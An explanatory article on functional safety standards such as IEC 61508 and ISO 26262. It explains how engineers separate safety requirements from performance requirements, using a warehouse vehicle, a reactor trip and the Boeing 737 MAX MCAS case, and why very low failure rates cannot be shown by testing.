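# Functional safety standards and the separation of safety requirements from performance requirements

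## What functional safety is and what the two kinds of requirement are

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with electrical, electronic and software functions meant to protect people from machines, plants and vehicles. These range from an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens a guard to the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. The field's central document is IEC 61508, a seven-part standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical technology.

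Engineers write two kinds of requirement for machines that need such protection. A safety requirement is one whose violation can lead to harm, and engineers derive it by analysing how the machine could hurt someone. A performance requirement concerns how well the machine does its task, such as its speed, yield, comfort or accuracy. Failing to meet it does not by itself harm anyone. Functional safety standards set strict rules for safety requirements and mostly leave performance requirements to the manufacturer and the customer.

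A driverless warehouse vehicle has both a performance requirement and a safety requirement. It must carry goods from the shelves to a packing station at a set rate, say forty deliveries an hour, and it must stop before it touches anyone walking in the same aisles. *Industrial trucks* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers such vehicles, from automated guided vehicles to autonomous mobile robots. It has one clause on detecting people in the vehicle's path and another on testing that detection. The two requirements are the same whether programmers wrote the vehicle's navigation rules by hand or the vehicle learned to navigate from data, but showing that it will stop for people can be much harder if it learned from data.

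### Harm, hazard and risk

The field's vocabulary comes from Part 4 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, whether fast, like a fire or explosion, or slow, like a toxic release. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, depending on who is there and whether they can get away. For example, a vehicle that runs through an empty aisle without braking is a hazardous event even though no one is hurt. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

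The definition of harm has widened over time, which affects where safety ends and performance begins. A draft of the first edition under the same title, IEC (1997), counted damage to property or the environment as harm only if it then hurt people. The 2010 text counts such damage by itself. If the vehicle drops a pallet of glassware with nobody near, the result is a commercial loss under the older definition but harm under the newer one. A late delivery is not harm under either definition. IEC (2004), a short official guide to the standard, used the narrower definition but added that engineers could also use IEC 61508 for systems that protect equipment or products.

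The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so some risk may remain. The limit is tolerable risk, the risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Engineers cannot calculate that limit from the properties of a machine, so even a technical standard with failure rates down to one in a billion per hour depends on a social judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and for whom.

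### The equipment under control and its safety functions

IEC 61508 uses the term "equipment under control" for the machine, plant or vehicle that creates the hazard. In the warehouse, this is the vehicle's body, with its motor, wheels and load. The standard defines the equipment's control system separately, as the system that takes in signals from the process or an operator and produces the outputs that make the equipment run as its owner wants. Here it is the computer that plans routes and drives the motor, and most performance requirements apply to it. Engineers estimate the baseline risk from the equipment and its control system by assuming there is no protection. If that risk exceeds the tolerable level, they have to reduce it.

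The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), India's edition of a joint ISO and IEC technical report, gives the usual order of preference for reducing risk: an inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Making a vehicle lighter and slower and giving it soft bumpers are design measures, a scanner that triggers the brake is a protective device, and a warning sign is information. Functional safety covers the protective devices that have to act. The IEC guide gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor that switches the motor off in time is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat may guard against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to detect anything or respond.

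A safety function is intended to bring the equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Braking for a person in the aisle and limiting speed on a bend so that the load does not tip are two safety functions because they address different hazardous events, and each needs its own specification. The safe state is the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. For the warehouse vehicle on a level floor, this means standing still with the brake on. According to the IEC text, in some situations a safe state lasts only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. An aircraft in flight is an example.

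The safety-related system is everything that carries out the safety function. On the vehicle, this means the scanner, the logic that reads it, the wiring, the power supply and the brake. The system may be separate from the control system or part of it. If it is part of it, the control system is also safety-related. Engineers determine what belongs to the safety-related system by designating it. The navigation software may steer around people, which usually lowers the risk, but the engineers can count on this to reach the tolerable level only if they have designated the software as part of the protection and built it accordingly.

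### Random and systematic failure

Protection can fail because a part wears out or because somebody made a mistake, and the standards treat these causes separately. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a brake spring cracks. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but the failure rate across many parts is fairly steady, so engineers can measure it and use it in calculations.

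A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the specification, design, manufacture, operation or documentation, and only a change there removes it. Suppose the vehicle's specification put the scanner at waist height, and nobody thought of a worker kneeling to pick up a dropped box. The beam passes over that worker every time, on every vehicle of the series, and a new scanner at the same height doesn't help. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. According to the IEC draft of 1997, engineers can predict failure rates from random hardware faults with reasonable accuracy, but not from systematic ones.

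A study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, gives some evidence of how much the second sort of failure matters in practice. The HSE examined 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. An IEC overview of the standard reports that 44 percent had their primary cause in the specification, 15 percent in design and implementation, and 6 percent in installation and commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore in the system before it entered service. With only 34 incidents, a single case moves the figures by three points, so the exact shares mean little. But the specification share is still large, and better components would not have prevented those incidents.

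### From relay interlocks to IEC 61508

Safety engineering took shape as a discipline in the 1970s and 1980s, after a run of accidents in nuclear power stations, chemical works, railways and aircraft. According to the trade magazine EEJournal (2017), the first systems it dealt with were mechanical and electromechanical, with relays opening valves and managing pumps. In a relay interlock, opening the guard opens a switch, the relay coil loses its current, the contacts spring apart and the motor stops. A broken wire or a power cut also stops the motor, which is what engineers mean by "fail-safe". Such a circuit is simple enough that an engineer can list every way each part might fail and work out the result, so designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures.

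During the 1980s companies began to use programmable electronics for safety functions because they were cheaper over their lifetime and could do more, including checking themselves for faults. The early results were uneven. *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, lists poorly planned introductions, inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for validating software and doubts about the competence of the people involved. Even where the safety function was simple, the electronics carrying it out were far more complex than the hardwired circuits they replaced, so tests were still necessary but could no longer show by themselves that a system was safe.

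The IEC set up a task group in 1985 to consider a generic standard for such systems. In Britain, the HSE published guidelines on programmable electronics in 1987. According to Brazendale (1995), feedback on them showed a demand for a standard that would serve any industry. Drafts circulated under the number IEC 1508. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998 and the second in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts the third in early 2027. The drafters deliberately left the concept of fail-safe out of the first edition. They thought it useful for simple equipment with well-defined ways of failing, but the standard had to cover equipment of any complexity. The 2010 edition lets designers use the concept if they meet the other requirements.

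Several industries have their own functional safety standards. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in process plants such as refineries. For machinery, IEC 62061 covers electrical control systems, and ISO 13849 covers hydraulic and pneumatic ones as well. Aviation has a separate tradition, in which DO-178C guides the development of airborne software and grades it by how badly its failure could affect the aircraft. *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) describes the IEC standard as an initiative for industrial applications, as distinct from aerospace and military ones.

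### The two halves of a safety requirement

A complete safety requirement states what the safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. The IEC guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. The hazard analysis defines the function, which is to stop the blade within one second if the cover rises by 5 millimetres or more. The risk assessment then determines how reliable the stop must be, based on how severe an injury could be, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and how often the operator lifts the cover, from less than once a month to many times a day. Worse injuries and more frequent exposure require a more reliable stop. The guide's finished requirement combines the function with a safety integrity level of 2, on a scale where 4 is the strictest.

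This second half is called safety integrity, which the IEC draft defines as the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated time. Integrity is judged against the function as specified, so a system can have excellent integrity and still be dangerous if the specification is wrong. An interlock that stops the blade after three seconds, without fail for twenty years, will still injure operators who reach the blade sooner. An interlock with the right one-second limit but a flimsy switch is also dangerous, because the switch may fail.

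For the warehouse vehicle the function half takes a little arithmetic. If the vehicle travels at speed *v*, the safety system needs a time *t* to detect a person and apply the brake, and the brake then slows the vehicle at a constant rate *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

For example, a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a 0.3-second delay before the brake takes effect and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, travels 0.45 metres before braking starts and 0.75 metres after, or 1.2 metres in all. With some margin added, the requirement might read, "When a person is in the path at 1.5 metres or less, the vehicle shall cut its drive and brake to a standstill before contact." The integrity half would then state how often this function may fail.

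The safety requirement and the delivery target both depend on speed. If a manager raises the speed to 2 metres per second to gain a few deliveries, the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 1.9 metres, and a scanner that triggers at 1.5 metres no longer leaves enough room to stop. When separate requirements depend on the same physical quantity, anyone who changes it to meet one has to check the other.

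### Performance requirements, and three meanings of "performance"

Engineers can tell which kind a requirement is by supposing that the machine violates it while everything else works, and considering the result. A vehicle that makes thirty deliveries an hour when its owner wanted forty has missed a performance requirement. A vehicle that brakes for a shadow also performs worse, because it loses time, but it is standing still, and the standards class this as a safe failure. A vehicle that does not brake for a person has violated its safety requirement even if it meets its delivery target that day, so engineers cannot detect the violation from the delivery count.

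The answer depends on the setting. If the same vehicle carries blood to a hospital's operating theatre, a late delivery can lead to harm. This is why, according to the IEC guide, nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and its environment.

Engineers use the word "performance" in more than one sense, which causes confusion. A performance requirement uses the everyday sense, which is how well a machine does its task. A conveyor that runs too slowly, for example, loses money. Engineers also speak of the performance of a safety function, meaning how well it acts once called on, such as how fast a blade stops or from how far away a scanner detects a person. Poor performance in this sense can seriously injure someone, so figures like these belong in the safety requirement, in its function half.

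The remaining use is the technical term "Performance Level" in ISO 13849, the machinery standard. A Performance Level grades the ability of a control system's safety-related parts to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions, and there are five levels, according to BSI (2023), the British standards body. Despite their name, the levels measure integrity, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023) has a clause on how they correspond to the integrity levels of IEC 61508. They also apply to the warehouse vehicle. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, reports in *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) that the standard for driverless trucks sets Performance Levels for functions such as detecting persons and braking. A higher level makes a dangerous failure of the brake less likely, but it does not make the vehicle faster or shorten its braking distance.

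The IEC's guide adds to the confusion by calling the integrity of the blade's interlock the "performance requirements of the safety function" and describing safety integrity levels as levels of "safety performance". If a data sheet for the warehouse vehicle listed forty deliveries an hour, a stopping time of 1.3 seconds and Performance Level d for the braking function, only the delivery rate would be a performance requirement.

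## How hazard analysis decides which requirements concern safety

Engineers separate safety requirements from performance requirements through a hazard and risk analysis, before they design any protection. They list the hazardous events, estimate the risk of each one without protection, compare it with the tolerable risk, and assign the necessary risk reduction to safety functions. The risk reduction assigned to each function determines its safety integrity level (SIL). If engineers cannot trace a requirement to a listed hazardous event, it remains a performance requirement.

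### Finding the gap between actual and tolerable risk

Process plants usually draw up the list through a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), specialists in design, operation and maintenance go through the plant drawings section by section. For each section they combine a physical quantity, such as pressure or flow, with a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". In Lundteigen's example, the team considers "more pressure" in a tank that separates gas from liquid. If an outlet valve closed by mistake, the pressure could rise and the tank could explode.

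The hazard list includes only events that can hurt someone, so this step separates safety requirements from performance requirements. But if the team misses such an event, nobody writes a safety requirement for it.

The engineers then estimate how often each event would happen without the safety function, and how bad it would be. The ordinary control system prevents many of these events, and the engineers may count that protection in their estimate, up to a limit. If they claim that a control function fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years of continuous running), they must treat the control system as safety-related and build it to the matching SIL. The safety consultant Fowler (2022) draws attention to this rule in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*. It prevents a company from counting software that it built for performance as strong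 protection.

Somebody also has to decide how much risk is tolerable. According to Lundteigen, the offshore oil and gas industry often accepts the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape routes or the support structure, no more than once in 10,000 years. British practice adds a middle band of risk, in which a company must keep making improvements until the cost of further improvements is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

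Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, doubts that the standard's definition of tolerable risk, which appeals to society's current values, can settle such figures. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads. People kept driving, so in some sense they accepted the risk, and by the standard's definition the roads were safe. Campaigns to reduce the deaths would then go against society's values. The objection is fair. In practice, a regulator or a company chooses the number, and the rest of the calculation starts from it.

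The required risk reduction is the frequency without protection divided by the tolerable frequency. In another of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank exceeds its design limit once every five years, and the company can tolerate this once every 10,000 years, so the protection must reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000. Engineers can assign the whole factor to one electronic safety function, which may then fail on at most 1 in 2,000 demands. They can also divide it between a function that fails on at most 1 in 100 demands and a measure of another type that fails on at most 1 in 20, provided the two are independent. If the other measure is a purely mechanical relief valve, it receives no SIL, because functional safety standards do not cover its design.

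### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 measures a function's integrity in one of two ways, depending on how often the function is needed. Lundteigen puts the boundary at one demand a year. Below that, the function works in low-demand mode, and the measure is the average probability that it fails dangerously on demand. At one demand a year or more, it works in high-demand mode, and if it acts constantly as part of normal operation, it works in continuous mode. The measure for both of these modes is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

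| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor in low demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
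| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider such functions unrealistic to build and run, although many railway signalling functions meet it. If the calculation calls for a level stricter than SIL 4, Lundteigen advises redesigning the equipment. The level applies to a safety function, not a device, so a manufacturer who sells a "SIL 2 scanner" means that the scanner can form part of functions up to SIL 2. The level also determines how much care developers must take over the design and software, because the failure figures do not capture every human mistake.

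### A reactor trip and a vehicle's brake

Suppose that the cooling of a chemical reactor fails and the reactor overheats 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Without protection, each overheating would cause an explosion. The company can tolerate 0.0002 explosions a year, or one in 5,000 years. It plans a trip, a safety function that shuts off the feed when the temperature passes a limit. An explosion then requires both an overheating and a failed trip:

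explosions per year = overheatings per year × probability that the trip fails.

The trip's probability of failure must therefore be at most 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. Ten years may pass between demands, and a valve could stick in that time without anyone noticing. The measure is therefore the probability that the trip is broken when the reactor needs it, and regular tests lower that probability by finding such faults.

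A performance decision can change this result. If the company ran the reactor hotter to raise its yield, and it then overheated once every two years, the trip would be allowed to fail on at most 4 in 10,000 demands, which corresponds to SIL 3.

The warehouse vehicle needs its stop function far more often. Suppose someone steps into its path ten times an hour. A stop function as reliable as the reactor's trip, failing on 2 in 1,000 demands, would fail to stop for someone about every fifty hours. The right measure here is also the rate of dangerous failures, not the probability of failure on demand. If the scanner breaks undetected, the next person arrives about six minutes later, long before any maintenance check. Nearly every dangerous failure therefore leads to a collision, and the two rates are effectively the same.

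If the company can tolerate one such collision in 1,000 years of operation, at 4,000 working hours a year, the limit is one dangerous failure in 4 million hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That rate falls within SIL 2 in the table's last column and corresponds roughly to Performance Level d in the machinery standard.

### The automotive and aviation versions

The automotive standard, ISO 26262, replaces these frequencies with three graded judgements about each hazardous event. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often the car is in a situation where the event could hurt someone. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how hard it would be for a typical driver, or another person involved, to avoid the harm. In the standard's table, events whose three numbers add up to 10 are rated ASIL D, the strictest automotive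 level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any category, means the event needs no safety requirement under the standard, and engineers label it QM, for "quality management".

Losing the brakes on all four wheels is rated S3, E4 and C3. These add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. A car that will not start in its owner's driveway injures nobody, so its severity is S0 and the result is QM. The manufacturer will still want to fix the fault to satisfy its customers.

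An event that could kill (S3) is still rated QM if it arises only in very rare situations (E1) and most drivers could handle it (C2), because these ratings add up to 6. The line between QM and the higher ratings separates risks that the standard accepts without special treatment from those that need it. Its position depends partly on what engineers assume about drivers.

Aviation grades functions from A to E by the worst effect their failure could have: A is catastrophic, B hazardous, C major, D minor, and E no effect on safety.

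### Why an analysis of failures cannot show safety

The SIL table deals only with how often a safety function fails. Fowler argues that engineers must first ask how much the function would achieve if it never failed. Even then it would remove only part of the risk, because there are always some situations that it cannot handle. How much it removes depends on what it does and how well it does it. A real function removes less, because it sometimes fails to act and sometimes acts wrongly. In slightly simplified notation, Fowler's equation is

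Δ*R*(actual) = Δ*R*(max) − Δ*R*(corrupt) − Δ*R*(loss).

Δ*R*(actual) is the risk reduction that the function achieves, and Δ*R*(max) is the reduction it would achieve without failures. Δ*R*(loss) is the part of the original risk that returns when the function fails to act. Δ*R*(corrupt) is the new risk that the function introduces by acting at the wrong time or in the wrong way.

For example, suppose a fleet of warehouse vehicles would injure 100 people a year without a stop function, and the company can tolerate one injury a year. Even if the waist-height scanners never failed, they would miss workers who kneel, and four injuries a year would remain, three more than the company can tolerate. Δ*R*(max) is therefore 96. Failures to brake add an average of half an injury a year. Unnecessary sudden braking, which throws loads onto bystanders, adds another half. The achieved reduction is therefore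 95, leaving five injuries a year.

An analysis of failures covers only the two terms that engineers subtract and leaves out the function's range, timing and accuracy, so it cannot show that the system is safe. In Fowler's example of a signal-controlled pedestrian crossing, the lights might never fail and still change too soon for people who walk slowly. He therefore wants engineers to specify the crossing time from the number and abilities of the pedestrians, and to show that a failure-free crossing would reduce the risk enough, before they set any failure rates.

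Fowler directs this criticism at the 1999 edition of EN 50126, a European railway standard, and at the 2015 version of the method for assessing air traffic management systems from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation. He thinks both pay too much attention to reliability and too little to what the system does.

Fowler sees similar confusion in claims about self-driving cars. In 2021 Britain's transport secretary promoted them by pointing out that 85 percent of road accidents involve human error, and the head of a motor industry association said that automated driving could save 3,900 lives in a decade. Fowler objects that such claims include the accidents drivers cause but leave out the countless accidents they prevent. Removing the driver also removes that prevention, so an automated car has to be at least as good at preventing accidents as the person it replaces, and a low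 failure rate does not establish that.

The air traffic and railway methods can be defended when new equipment does the same job under the same conditions as the old. These systems have been in service for decades, so past experience already supports Δ*R*(max), and engineers can reasonably concentrate on new ways the equipment could fail. This defence is much weaker when the job or the conditions change, as they do when software replaces a driver.

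Fowler acknowledges that engineers in transport often struggle to estimate the risk without protection, which the equation starts from. IEC 61508 lets them set a tolerable rate for the hazardous event instead, but they still have to show that the function can achieve it. The car industry has since come to treat harm from a function that has no fault as a separate subject.

### Essential performance in medical devices

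Medical engineering has a separate category for performance that patients depend on. IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, uses "basic safety" for protection against direct physical hazards such as electric shock and burns. It uses "essential performance" for a clinical function whose loss, or degradation beyond the manufacturer's specified limits, would create an unacceptable risk.

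A patient may die if an infusion pump delivers a heart drug at half the set rate, even though nobody receives an electric shock. Flow accuracy would be an ordinary performance requirement on a machine that fills shampoo bottles. On the infusion pump, the manufacturer has to identify it as essential, specify how far the flow may deviate, and control the risk that it deviates further. The time the pump takes to open a menu would normally remain a performance requirement.

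The category fits the previous section's definitions because violating the flow requirement can lead to harm. It is useful because a team that looks only for shocks, burns and moving parts could easily classify flow accuracy as a performance requirement. The warehouse vehicle can safely stop, but stopping a pump may endanger the patient.

### How the classification failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To improve handling, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Without it, the aircraft might not have met the rules on how an airliner must behave in manoeuvres. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed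 in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157. In both cases a false angle-of-attack reading had activated MCAS.

Boeing had considered both of the failures in Fowler's equation. It rated the loss of MCAS "minor", which made sense for a function that only improved handling. The danger was that MCAS would act when it should not. Boeing rated this failure "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. According to the Indonesian final report, as quoted by the trade publication AirInsight, a "major" rating did not oblige Boeing to use the more rigorous methods of analysis, which trace how individual faults combine and spread. Only "hazardous" and "catastrophic" conditions required those.

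The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, correct the movement at once and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not reproduce the false sensor reading that caused the movement. On the real flights, that reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stick shaker, which warns of a stall.

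The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine other aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move a little over one degree. The panel found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and it cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the rating depended on pilots who had not been told about the function.

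Pilots could recover from the fault, but far less reliably than the rating required. On the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the accident, a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim after several MCAS activations and landed safely. The crew of the accident flight countered MCAS more than twenty times before losing control. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not match Boeing's assumptions.

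JATR also objected to how Boeing calculated the probability of an MCAS failure outside normal flight. Boeing rated such a failure "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. To reach this figure, it multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range, so the probability of MCAS itself failing only had to be about 1 in 10,000. JATR thought the 1 in 1,000 was meant to help choose flight tests and should not have been used in the calculation.

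The function also changed after the analysis. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, which is why JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after this extension. The NTSB notes that pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator after the change and kept the same ratings. These findings are compatible because Boeing repeated the pilot evaluation but did not update the written safety assessment. The evaluation also left out the other alarms.

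Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the likelihood of losing control was not adequately considered in the design and certification of MCAS. The investigators also found fault with Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a parts supplier. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes their finding that the assumptions about the crew's response were "incorrect and inconsistent" with a rating of "major". In its own review, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor, repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser.

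A stricter rating would probably have exposed these weaknesses. Anyone who traced the effects of one false reading through the aircraft would have found the missing second sensor and the extra alarms. JATR's members had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a design it had already settled, although the assessments are meant to shape the design. They found that the assessments inherited from the previous 737 did not appear to have helped identify new hazards from MCAS.

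## Why safety requirements are proved differently from performance requirements

The owner of the warehouse vehicle can check its delivery rate in a week. At 40 deliveries an hour, the vehicle makes 3,200 deliveries in an 80-hour week, and if the rate is too low, someone adjusts the route planner and counts again. The stop function is allowed at most one dangerous failure in 4 million hours. A week without a collision is almost no evidence that the vehicle meets this limit, because a vehicle that failed a hundred times as often as the limit allows would also get through the week 99.8 percent of the time. Most of the differences in how engineers treat the two kinds of requirement arise because a short test can verify the delivery rate but not the rate of dangerous failures.

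### How engineers treat the two kinds of requirement

A performance requirement usually concerns a quantity people want to improve. Forty-two deliveries an hour are better than forty, but an owner might accept thirty-eight for a lower price. A safety requirement sets a limit that the company may not trade for speed or money.

Developers can release a new route planner and learn from the results, because a bad one only wastes time. But the first failure of the stop function may injure someone, so they need evidence that it works before they release it. An assessor's template from CASS (2023), a certification scheme for safety-related systems, shows what this involves for software under Part 3 of IEC 61508. Before the validation tests, the developers write down which input signals they will apply, in what sequence, and which outputs they expect. They also agree the scope of the plan with the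 assessor, so they cannot choose the pass criteria after seeing the results.

The team responsible for deliveries may retune the planner every night and keep whatever works, but CASS expects a documented request, an impact analysis and an authorisation for every change to safety software. This caution makes sense even for small edits. Suppose a programmer tries to reduce false stops by making the scanner take an extra 0.2 seconds to confirm that it has detected a person. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle travels another 0.3 metres in that time, which uses up its whole stopping margin.

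The developer's own tests are normally enough for a performance requirement, since the customer will soon notice if the tests were wrong. But people in the warehouse can't tell that a brake is ten times more likely to fail than it should be until it has failed. IEC 61508 therefore requires an independent assessment. At SIL 1 another person may carry it out, but at SIL 4 a separate organisation must do so.

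### How long a test would have to last

Suppose that dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate *r* per hour. The probability of running for *t* hours without one is then e^(−*rt*). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than *r*, engineers need a run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving it:

e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3/*r*.

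Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below one in ten million per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, takes about 30 million hours of operation without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one unit. For 99 percent confidence, it takes about 46 million hours.

An annex to IEC 61508 applies the same arithmetic to software that already has a service history. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table, which requires a continuously working function to run without failure for 30 million hours for SIL 2, 300 million for SIL 3 and 3 billion for SIL 4, at 95 percent confidence.

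The warehouse vehicle's limit requires 12 million hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each working 4,000 hours a year, could collect them in three years, but people would be walking in front of unproven vehicles all that time. The software would also have to stay the same, because the result applies only to the version that ran. A manufacturer that updates the stop function every month would have to restart the count after each update. According to Daniels and Tudor, the hardware and the conditions of use have to match too, and somebody has to record every fault.

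Functions that rarely have to act are easier to test. The reactor trip may fail on at most 2 in 1,000 demands, so by the same reasoning it needs about 1,500 demands without a failure. Waiting for that many real overheatings would take 15,000 years. Engineers can instead feed the trip a simulated temperature signal, which would take 250 hours at ten minutes per test. The results are valid only to the extent that the simulation resembles real overheatings.

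Daniels and Tudor object to the formula itself, because software often does not have a constant chance of failure. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020. By the formula, this supports a failure rate below about one in 11,700 hours, yet the program was certain to fail the next day. A tester who thought of leap years could have set the clock forward and found the fault in a minute. The 3/*r* figure is therefore a minimum, and it holds only if the test includes the conditions that matter.

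### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in an aircraft system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They then examined ways around the problem.

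Developers could find and fix faults, plot how reliability improves, and extend the curve to predict later reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the time programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third alone would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

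Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such curves flatten. Developers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are ones that tests seldom trigger. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults had caused errors only once in 5,000 years of execution.

In another approach, borrowed from hardware, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. If each of three versions independently fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers find the same inputs difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would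 have if their failures were independent. Extra versions may still improve reliability, but engineers can't calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying those of the versions. They would have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the complete system.

Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish failure rates below one in ten million per hour for real-time software. Engineers could lower the requirement or give up measuring, but Butler and Finelli found neither option appealing. They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs very rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Simulated overheatings help with the reactor trip for the same reason.

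Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To expect a million hours after such a test, the observer must already have had strong reasons, independent of the test, to expect them.

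Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and accepted that developers could now simulate far longer tests. The doubt then shifts to the simulation and to whether the checking program can recognise a wrong output. They thought their basic message still held, but denied others' assumption that they had set one numerical limit for all software.

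### Calculation for hardware and prescribed methods for software

The standards treat random and systematic failures differently. For random hardware failures, engineers calculate a probability. Suppose the reactor trip closes a valve, such valves stick at an average rate λ, and technicians test the valve every τ hours. If the valve sticks between tests, it stays stuck for τ/2 hours on average before anyone finds out. The probability that it is stuck when the reactor overheats is therefore about λτ/2. With a yearly test and a valve that sticks once in 5 million hours, this is roughly 0.0009, less than half of the 0.002 allowed for the whole trip. Engineers can estimate the sticking rate from thousands of identical valves in other plants, without having to observe this one for centuries.

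There is no comparable figure for a mistake in the trip's software. Lundteigen says the aim is to make the effect of systematic faults negligible by avoiding and correcting them. IEC 61508 therefore lists development methods and marks each as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at a given SIL. Developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended method.

According to Parasoft, a maker of software-testing tools, avoiding dynamic objects is recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2 upwards. A dynamic object is data for which the program reserves memory while running. If the stop function needed memory when someone stepped into the aisle and none was free, it might not brake.

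The difference between SIL 3 and SIL 4 is clearest in how developers write the specification. At SIL 3, CASS looks for a computer-aided specification tool or a semi-formal method, meaning a notation with precise rules. For the warehouse vehicle, this might be a diagram with the states "driving", "braking" and "standing" and an exact condition for each move between them. Developers must also show that the specification is complete, for example by going through every state.

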